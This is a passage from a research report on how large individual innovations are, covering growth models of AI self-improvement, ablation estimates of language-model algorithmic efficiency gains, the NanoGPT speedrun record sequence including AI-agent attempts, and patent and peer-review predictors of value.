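The models also assume that each idea is an independent draw. But recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar productivity, and two laboratories may try the same thing. Jones expects the results to hold if similarity falls quickly as recipes become less related, because a group of similar ideas then counts roughly as one draw.

However, duplication distorts estimates of α if it becomes more common as a field grows. If research grows by 4% a year, the number of distinct ideas by 2% and productivity by 1%, a researcher who counts all research as new draws would estimate an α of 4, when the true value is 2. With an α of 4, one record in 16 at least doubles the previous best, compared with one in four when α is 2.

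Kortum also assumes that each idea improves only one product. In *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts*, Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues (2026) found that French manufacturers often add several products at once. In an average year, fewer than 5% of firms created over 76% of new products, and the number of new products per firm had a Pareto-like tail. Their growth model therefore lets one innovation apply to many products, so a widely useful innovation can be large even if it improves each product only a little.

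### Models of AI research

Economists have begun to apply growth models to AI that improves its own algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a 1995 model by Jones and asks when progress becomes "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that better technology raises the growth rate even if the number of human researchers stays the same. According to the estimates it cites, past progress in software and AI algorithms does not meet this condition by itself. Progress could meet it if better AI also contributes to the research.

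Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips do twice as much of it. In Kortum's model, each doubling then multiplies research effort by 2 and divides research productivity by 2^β, so growth accelerates if β is below 1. With α = 5 and no learning, β is 5 and growth slows. With the same α but s = 0.9, β is 0.5, and every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 41%.

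Only one record in 32 doubles efficiency in either case. Progress can therefore accelerate because advances arrive more often, without individual advances becoming larger. This matters for the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which a rapid takeoff is often associated with large single advances. The calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could become the main constraint.

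*TasteVal* (2026) measures the "research taste" of AI systems, their skill in deciding which experiments to run, as a multiplier on the value of computation. In its model of a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to humans, progress becomes self-sustaining if the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. In Kortum's model, better taste is like having more draws. An AI system that could reliably discard the worst 90% of ideas without testing them would have the same effect as testing ten times as many. With α = 5, the best idea would then be 58% better.

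AI may also change which ideas researchers try. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automation makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but researchers may still choose less distant combinations. This is because automation also affects how quickly rivals replace an innovation and how many firms enter research, and these effects can outweigh the greater ease of combining distant ideas.

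*NOVA* (2026) models the cost of making discoveries with AI when some are much easier to find than others. The total cost of D discoveries rises as D^a, and a lower a means that rarer discoveries are easier to reach. Doubling the number of discoveries costs four times as much when a = 2 and about 2.1 times as much when a = 1.05. *NOVA* uses these values for elementary mathematics and open problems, but only as illustrations. They describe the number of discoveries, so they are not evidence about how valuable the largest ones are.

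None of these models provides a measured tail index for AI algorithms, and an estimate from total progress depends on the measure used for the number of ideas tried. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI patents and publications doubled about every ten years over the long run, while computing resources doubled about every two. The number of ideas tried therefore rose by 7% a year if it tracked publications, or 35% if it tracked computing. For the same rate of progress, the second figure implies an α five times as high, even before allowing for learning. Measurements of individual algorithms avoid this problem because they do not require counting the ideas that failed.

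## Measured efficiency gains from language-model algorithms

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much that component contributes. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to attribute the progress of language models to separate innovations. They were trying to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of published models and concluded that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

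### From a difference in loss to a gain

Removing a component usually means replacing it with an older one, because a network can't train without certain parts, such as an optimiser, the rule that adjusts its parameters. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and retrained the model. They tried several learning rates for each version, since unsuitable training settings can make a component look worse than it is.

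The loss falls as training uses more computation, so the researchers compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them achieved. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200. If the modern version reaches this loss with 10¹⁵ FLOP and a version with one older component needs 1.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern component has a compute-efficiency gain of m = 1.44.

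Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computation. In these experiments, a modern Transformer trained with C FLOP had a loss of roughly

1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

No model can get below the 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. Halving the computation multiplies the rest of the loss by 2^0.093, an increase of only 6.7%. Near a loss of 5.3, that adds about 0.23. A component that lowers the loss from 5.53 to 5.3 is therefore as useful as doubling the computation.

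### Mostly small gains

The table lists the gains in order of size. Some innovations were too hard to test in a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for those from other published work.

| Innovation | What it changes | Gain (m) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of each adjustment varies during training | under 1.05 | Ablation |
| RMSNorm | The formula that keeps values inside the network in a workable range | 1.09 | Ablation |
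| SwiGLU | The function that transforms signals within each layer | 1.17 | Ablation |
| Rotary positional encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 | Ablation |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The optimiser | 1.67 | Ablation |
| Better tokenisers | How software splits text into pieces | 1.68 | Published estimate |
| Normalising earlier | Rescaling values before each processing step, not after | 1.87 | Ablation |
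| Mixture of experts | How much of the network works on each input | about 2 | Published estimates |
| Better data selection | Which text the model learns from | up to 3 | Published estimate |
| Rebalancing | The split of computation between model size and data | 3.7 at 2023 scale | Calculation |
| LSTM to Transformer | The basic design of the network | 352 at 2023 scale | Extrapolation |

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the leading design before the Transformer. It reads text in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. On a logarithmic scale, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributed as much to efficiency as 16 improvements the size of rotary encoding.

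The smaller figures are approximate. Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates of 1.1 to 1.7 for rotary encoding. They also note that in some studies SGD, the older optimiser, performs almost as well as its successors when researchers choose its settings carefully.

The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The modern Transformer differs from a version close to the 2017 original in four ways: SwiGLU, rotary encoding, the normalisation method and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, they measured a gain of 1.33. For all the tested changes since the LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

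Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total under both methods of measurement, though by different amounts. Curves fitted to models of many sizes gave a total of 1.33 for the four changes and 7.9 for the whole sequence, while individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components depend on each other. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Testing each part by swapping the old version into a modern car would therefore overstate every part's contribution. Surveys overstate the value of interdependent patents in the same way.

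### Gains that grow with computation

Even with published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenisers included, the innovations account for only about a 76-fold efficiency gain in small models. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is nearly 300 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains are larger in bigger training runs.

They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design. The part of the loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.089) for the early-style Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs computation proportional to

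C^(0.089/0.067) = C^1.33

The gain (the LSTM's computation divided by the Transformer's) therefore grows as C^0.33, so each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 77 at the computation typical of 2017 and, by extrapolation, about 1,300 at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 in the 2023 estimate to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a factor of 3.7 to rebalancing.

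Rebalancing is the easier case to work through, because both recipes and the loss have explicit formulas. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as "Chinchilla" scaling. Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D pieces of text, is

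1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a model of 50 billion parameters and leaves enough computation for only 43 billion pieces of text. The two fractions come to 0.09 and 0.43, so the loss is 2.22, and most of the avoidable part comes from having too little data. The Chinchilla recipe reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7. The same formulas give these results at other scales:

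| Computation, FLOP | Parameters, Kaplan recipe | Parameters, Chinchilla recipe | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 0.23 billion | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 0.64 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,190 billion | 41 billion | 18 |

The recipes are nearly the same at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the mistake made almost no difference until training runs became much larger. A researcher who tested the correction at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no improvement.

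### A few innovations carry the total

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM for 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, rebalancing for 16%, and everything else for 12%. They conclude that progress is less even than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

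However, the benefits of a rare innovation can arrive gradually. Much of the Transformer's efficiency gain appeared only as companies trained larger models. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, even though the algorithm never changes and is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Very few innovations can therefore produce a large total gain that follows a smooth trend.

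The total is also very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the progress, so the concentration of progress in those two innovations is better supported than the size of the total.

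Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, objects in a post for Epoch AI that the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and that gains might grow differently within that range. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow their gap with Transformers, which researchers have spent much more effort tuning. Gundlach and colleagues do not know how many developers followed the Kaplan recipe, so the contribution of rebalancing is partly hypothetical.

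Earlier findings differ on whether a new design changes how fast the loss falls as computation increases. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little difference between designs or optimisers, but also one by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers improved faster than LSTMs at modelling speech. In 2025, Sanderson and colleagues classified innovations as compute-dependent or compute-independent, and suggested that the switch to Transformers might be compute-dependent. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat below the new figure.

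Mixture of experts may also be a scale-dependent innovation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one paper that estimates its gain as 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates it as 20 at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain rises with computation. If the gain from mixture of experts was 7 in 2023 instead of 2, and the other gains stayed the same, the total would be nearly 12,000, and scale-dependent innovations would account for about 97% of it.

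Scale-dependence makes the size of an advance harder to define. The same algorithm is a bigger advance if researchers discover it later, because they can immediately use it in a larger training run. Forethought adds that the advance is also easier to notice later, since even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. If experiments keep growing, past gains measured at the time of discovery could be a poor guide to the size of future ones.

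The measured gain also depends on how much computation a company uses when it compares its old and new algorithms. In Davidson's invented example, the gain is 3.3 at the new model's scale but 2.5 at the previous year's scale. The lower figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs.

### How much comes from better data

In the same Epoch AI post, Ho argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, but their designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers replaced lightly filtered web pages in their training data with carefully selected text, material written by experts and text generated by other AI models.

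Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce especially large apparent gains. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. But this comparison leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so distillation saves computation for someone who already has that model but is not a way to build a more capable one from scratch.

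Gundlach and colleagues could not easily test the effect of training data, because losses measured on different collections of text aren't comparable. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), avoids this problem by comparing models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

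These gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. They describe the effects of data and model recipes as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add on a benchmark do not necessarily multiply when converted into computation.

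The importance of data may also change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, whereas large models can learn from a wider range of text. Forethought cites a study that found the advantage of filtering shrinks as computation grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since different data would improve scores on programming tests.

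The data explanation is a convincing correction to the LSTM-based account, especially for performance on benchmarks, but it is much less informative about how unequal individual improvements are. A new dataset combines many decisions about what to collect, remove and repeat, so the gain of 12 could come from hundreds of small changes or mostly from one good filter. Distinguishing these cases would require ablating each step.

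### Byrnes's regrouping

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes sorts much of the same evidence into five categories, the first of which is improvements to the core learning algorithm. Excluding the Transformer and the correction to how its model size is balanced against training data, Byrnes thinks these improvements have probably raised efficiency no more than about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. This guess combines a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for improvements they left out.

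Another category is methods that let a model handle longer texts. These may be very important, but Byrnes has no estimate of their gain. Better data is a separate category, and so are changes that are hard to measure as efficiency gains, such as training a model on human feedback or teaching it to reason before answering.

The remaining category is optimisation for particular hardware. FlashAttention, for example, can make training up to three times as fast in some cases without changing the number of calculations. Byrnes argues that such gains have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. New hardware creates new inefficiencies to remove, so engineers can keep finding improvements without raising overall efficiency. Counting each improvement as algorithmic progress, and the new chips as additional computation, would count some of the progress twice.

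Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than training GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this reduction came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for core algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show that the account is possible but don't confirm it. Byrnes also admits having no experience training language models.

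The regrouping matters for forecasts because the categories may have different limits and tails. A single distribution fitted to all of them would mix permanent improvements in learning with fixes that each new generation of chips requires.

### Innovations missing from the sample

Published innovations are a selected group. Gundlach and colleagues chose important ones that had already become standard, so their list leaves out ideas that failed. This omission doesn't matter when predicting the size of the next successful improvement, but it would lead someone to greatly overestimate the gain from the next idea a researcher tries.

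The smallest successes are probably missing too. A gain of 2% is hard to distinguish from random differences between training runs, and few people would write a paper about it. Omitting these small gains makes the typical gain look too large. Enough of them could also account for a substantial part of total progress, since 35 gains of 2% together double efficiency.

Small experiments miss other innovations whose benefits appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even reduce performance in a small model but improve it in a large one. Conversely, according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A published gain measured on a small model may therefore be higher or lower than the gain in the largest training runs.

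The most serious gap is that companies keep many of their best methods secret. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

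Secrecy could bias the sample in either direction. Companies have the strongest reason to hide their largest advances, which would make the published tail too thin. But large advances are harder to keep secret once hundreds of employees know about them, while small adjustments to a company's own system may never interest anyone else.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, roughly described the hidden distribution in 2025, in a passage Byrnes quotes. He said that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes find gains of about 2x, and "every once in a while" find one of about 10x. On a logarithmic scale, one 10x gain is worth nearly 13 gains of 1.2x, so even rare large advances could account for much of the progress. Amodei did not give the frequencies needed to calculate their share. His figures also cover better ways of running models on hardware, so they are not strictly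 comparable with the gains in the ablations.

Even for published methods, a measure based on FLOP leaves out important benefits. Some normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules save little computation but make training more stable. Patel and Han think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. An innovation with a measured gain of 1.1 in a small model could therefore matter enormously if a large model would fail without it.

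### The overall rate

Estimates of total progress include secret innovations if they affect the models that companies release. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure corresponds to a gain of about 2.8 times a year, while the total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for corresponds to 2.1 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI reports a gain of about 6 times a year from its main method, with a range of 2 to 50 times across model families.

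Ho's personal best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The range is wide partly because outsiders often don't know how much computation a model used, and partly because simple statistical models assume every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction. Efficiency might be growing up to nine times more slowly than Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, doubling about every six years instead of every eight months.

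These estimates may also be out of date. In the OpenAI data that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyse, the pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so it can't be converted into a compute-efficiency gain using the curves from other experiments.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated training computation more for recent models than for older ones, they also underestimated recent algorithmic progress. If training runs are growing slowly, less of that progress can come from old innovations becoming more effective at larger scale, so more of it must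 come from new algorithms or better data.

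## Record sequences in speedrunning and machine-learning benchmarks

A table of records gives the date and size of each improvement, including small ones that research papers tend to leave out.

Most machine-learning benchmarks have only a few records, so in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI started with video-game speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible.

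### Video-game records

Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on the website speedrun.com and kept every category (a game played under particular rules) with at least 50 world records. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records up to October 2022. They measured each improvement by the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new one, which is close to the percentage saved when the improvement is small. After t records, the typical improvement was about

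0.083 × t^(−0.93)

The typical improvement is 8% after the first record, 1% after ten and 0.2% after 50. The power law describes this decline and does not mean that improvement sizes follow a Pareto distribution. The model assumes that sizes are lognormal around the trend, with an estimated log spread of 1.07.

The model gives each category its own starting level and rate of decline, but assumes that these come from bell curves shared by all the categories. This makes it a random-effects model, which can use data from other games to improve the forecast for a game with few records. Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 later improvements. The average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for a forecast of no improvement. The model's advantage was much smaller on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, because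 a few big jumps that no method predicted well accounted for most of the total.

The timing of records is a problem for growth models that treat ideas as independent draws. If attempts came at a constant rate, the wait for a new record would grow about 2.7-fold each time, but the actual waits stayed constant or grew slowly. Jones's model avoids this by letting the number of draws grow exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that one can fit any sequence of records by choosing both the number of draws and their distribution. If so, one cannot infer the tail index of the distribution of ideas from a record sequence alone.

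### Machine-learning benchmarks up to 2021

Erdil and Sevilla then collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with results up to November 2021. They measured progress by the change in the log odds of an error, so cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% counts about the same as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%.

When tested on the latest improvement in each of 254 benchmarks, the model had an average error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no change. But even the longest sequence had only 13 improvements, too few to establish a power law. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%.

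Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times as large as recent ones. With the fitted log spread of 1.08 around the trend, an improvement ten times the typical size is 2.1 standard deviations up, and a bell curve puts about one in 60 above that level. As a check, they found that about 2% of the model's errors were off by a factor of 7.4, roughly as the bell curve implies. The odds of much larger jumps depend on the assumed curve.

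These data end a year before the release of ChatGPT, and error rates do not convert directly into compute savings. A longer sequence, measured in training time, has since become available.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. The model has about 124 million parameters, the target loss is 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, and everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a 45-minute run from May 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, who had set out to reproduce GPT-2. The factors below come from the record table in Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), which the project has kept updating:

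| Date | Records | Factor gained by each record, in order | Minutes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2 | 1.43 | 31.4 |
| October 2024 | 3–7 | 1.26, 1.12, 1.47, 1.16, 1.09 | 12.0 |
| November 2024 | 8–13 | 1.11, 1.32, 1.05, 1.08, 1.43, 1.08 | 4.66 |
| December 2024 | 14–17 | 1.06, 1.12, 1.04, 1.06 | 3.57 |
| January 2025 | 18–21 | 1.05, 1.08, 1.05, 1.02 | 2.93 |
| May 2025 | 22–24 | 1.008, 1.004, 1.004 | 2.97 |
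| July 2025 | 25–27 | 1.024, 1.012, 1.016 | 2.82 |
| August–September 2025 | 28–39 | 1.002, 1.030, 1.005, 1.023, 1.012, 1.023, 1.007, 1.008, 1.013, 1.005, 1.003, 1.012 | 2.45 |
| October 2025 | 40–41 | 1.038, 1.006 | 2.35 |

New timing rules and newer software raised the time of record 21 to 3.01 minutes, so the factor for record 22 starts from there. Together the 40 improvements multiply to a factor of 19.7. The median is 1.034 and the largest is 1.47. On a logarithmic scale, the top three account for 37% of the total gain and the top five for 54%:

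| Record | Factor | What changed | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | Table sizes, activation function, starting values and normalisation | 13% |
| 2 | 1.43 | Learning rate and rotary encoding | 12% |
| 12 | 1.43 | Much longer context, using a faster attention library | 12% |
| 9 | 1.32 | Shortcuts between layers, momentum schedule and a soft limit on outputs | 9% |
| 3 | 1.26 | Muon, a new optimiser | 8% |

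All five date from 2024, and much of the inequality arises because improvements got smaller over time. The median gain was 8.7% in the first 20 improvements and 1.0% in the next 20. The largest tenth of all 40 improvements account for 46% of the total gain, but within each group of 20, the largest tenth account for only about 27% of the group's gain. The log spread of the gains within each group is about 0.8, somewhat less than in Erdil and Sevilla's model.

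Improvements then stopped shrinking. By March 2026, 77 records had brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, according to an April note by METR (2026). The 36 records after the 41st improved the time by an average of 1.4% each, compared with 1.3% for the previous 20. If improvements had kept shrinking as they do in video games, the average would have fallen by almost half.

The early decline probably reflects how much existing research the first contestants could borrow. METR classified the first 20 records as mostly imported or adapted from published work, with Muon the only invention. A third of later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and inventions 1.6. The biggest factors in the table therefore mostly reflect how outdated the starting recipe was, and are a poor guide to the size of new discoveries.

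The sequence is also a weak test of the one-in-fifty estimate. From record 7 to record 41, no improvement was more than five times the median of the previous five. If each of those 35 improvements had a 2% chance of being a tenfold jump, the chance of seeing none would be about 50%.

### Algorithms and hardware

Training time depends on how much text the model needs and how quickly the chips process it. The original run used 10 billion pieces of text and record 41 used 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while the time per piece fell only 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of the gain therefore came from learning more from each piece of text, which is mainly an algorithmic improvement.

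This understates engineering's contribution, because faster code also made it feasible to use algorithms that do more work on each piece of text. Nine records list only engineering changes, such as upgrading the PyTorch software or sending data between chips more efficiently, and account for about 12% of the total gain. Including record 12, which combined a faster library with a change in how much text the model could consider at once, raises the figure to 24%.

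Engineering matters more over a longer period. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware became 707 times as fast after 2019. FLOP efficiency rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which over seven years would explain only about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Improvements found by AI agents

In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known NanoGPT records, with or without hints. That September, a system from the company Hiverge helped set a new record. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for a system called Locus and 1.6% for its own system, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. These gains are close to the average for records at the time. A fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed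 for months. The official history credits a human alongside the AI for each of these records, so it is unclear how much the systems did alone.

In a second study, published in July, METR (2026) had six agents work without human help, starting from record 78, each with a budget of about $10,000. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. The best agents matched what people would achieve with up to about $3,000, a gain of little more than 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code.

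Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents borrowed heavily from ideas people had posted publicly. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents found no improvement.

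Prime Intellect then tested 18 models without internet access and reported the results in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in nearly nine days. This was a reduction by a factor of 1.21, compared with 1.27 for the human record of 2,600. The model made a series of changes, and one late find that Prime Intellect singles out saved 31 steps, or about 1%. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method.

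The agents in these experiments made progress through small gains, but the experimental setups made large gains unlikely. The METR agents started from a recipe that people had refined for almost two years, and the Prime Intellect agents could not change the network's design.

### Failed attempts and noise

Record tables leave out the ideas that failed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen lines of research, including new optimisers, activation functions and training schedules. About a third of the ideas failed at the first test, and most of the others made no difference or made things worse. The one that worked removes from the attention layers information that the network already has elsewhere. It cut the training time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or 0.7%.

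Several other ideas saved some time but lost more to the extra compilation they triggered. Optimisers that need thousands of steps to warm up also failed, because the whole run lasts only about 1,500 steps. Some of these ideas might work in longer training runs despite failing here.

Prime Intellect has published the logs of its agents' runs, including the failures. Researchers could use the logs to estimate the distribution of gains from everything the agents tried, although the agents sometimes abandoned ideas too early or tested them with unsuitable settings.

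The smallest improvements are also hard to distinguish from noise. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target loss by 0.001, but the organisers kept them because an earlier change by the organisers themselves seemed to be the cause. In the Yale students' tests, a difference of 0.001 in loss corresponded to about 0.5% of the training time, more than the gain from some records.

### Bundled and divided improvements

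One record can combine several ideas. Record 5 included four changes, and if each contributed equally, its factor of 1.47 would be the product of four factors of about 1.10. A January 2026 record by ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, saved 5.6 seconds, of which 5.1 came from a new way to represent pairs of adjacent words. The other half-second came from fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced, so it only recovered lost time.

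Contestants can also spread one idea over several records. The record that introduced Muon gained a factor of 1.26, record 4 improved Muon, and record 6 divided its extra work between the chips. Together these three records gained a factor of 1.63, which would be the largest improvement in the table if they were counted as one.

The effect of some changes depends on which other changes are present. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, Claude Fable 5 made progress by testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. In the May experiment, removing earlier additions that had become harmful improved the best result by about 20 steps.

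### Gains at larger scale

Much of the speedrun's gain carried over to larger models. In January 2025, scaling up the recipe to a model with 350 million parameters cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 11.9, compared with about 15 for the small model at the time. With 1.5 billion parameters, the October 2024 recipe matched GPT-2 on a reasoning test for $233 instead of $576, a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 for the small model. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was about 90% of the small model's in the first case and 70% in the second, though the second comparison uses a different test of performance.

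Both models are tiny by current standards, and *Modded-NanoGPT* acknowledges that some of its methods, such as the soft limit on outputs introduced in record 9 and tightened in record 18, probably won't work at much larger scale. But Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun.

Muon has spread furthest, and developers have used it to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR classifies it as a breakthrough, yet its first record ranks fifth by size, behind one that METR describes as essentially a switch to a new software library.

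## Picking the most valuable ideas in advance

If experts could have predicted Muon's success from a description of the idea, a forecaster should ask them how much each new idea will help, instead of picking a number at random from the sizes of past improvements.

How much this helps depends on how well the available information predicts value. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a prediction explains. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation. If values are lognormal and the information explains a share R² of the variance in log value, the log spread left for one particular idea is

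σ × √(1 − R²)

If σ is 2, predictions with an R² of 1% leave a spread of 1.99, and predictions with an R² of 49% still leave 1.43, so predictions would have to be very accurate to eliminate the heavy tail.

### Signs of a valuable patent

Researchers can directly test how well public patent records indicate a patent's value by comparing them with inventors' valuations in the PatVal survey. Gambardella and colleagues used four indicators: the number of citations a patent receives, references it makes, claims it contains, and countries in which its owner applied for it. All four are correlated with value, but together they explain only 2.7% of its variance. Allowing for country, technology and patent class raises this to 11.3%.

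An observer on the filing date would do worse, because citations come later and explain as much of the variance as the other three indicators combined. But some of the unexplained variance comes from inventors guessing at the value. If random error makes up half the variance in their answers, as the comparison with managers suggested, the indicators explain about 5% of the variance in true value, or 23% with the other information included. Even explaining 23% would only reduce a log spread of 2 to about 1.75.

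The amount of work behind a patent is also a weak guide to its value. In *The Determinants of the Private Value of Patented Inventions*, Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2011) estimate that 1% more working time raises the value of a patent by 0.04% and the number of related patents by about 0.2%. Doubling the work would therefore produce about 15% more patents, each worth about 3% more. Inventors with highly cited earlier patents produced more patents for the same effort, but those patents were less valuable.

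The economists conclude that firms have more control over how many inventions they make than over how much each is worth, which also depends on demand and on other products. However, they measured only the part of value that public indicators predict. Effort and experience might have a larger effect on the rest.

### Peer reviewers

Reviewers know far more about a project than patent records contain. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score research proposals, and each proposal gets a percentile rank, where lower is better. *What does peer review know?*, a post on Matt Clancy's Substack, reviews several studies that find such scores predict later impact. The largest is a 2015 analysis by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

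Li and Agha compared proposals from the same panel and year, controlling for the applicant's record, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored proposals, which suggests that reviewers can recognise some exceptional projects.

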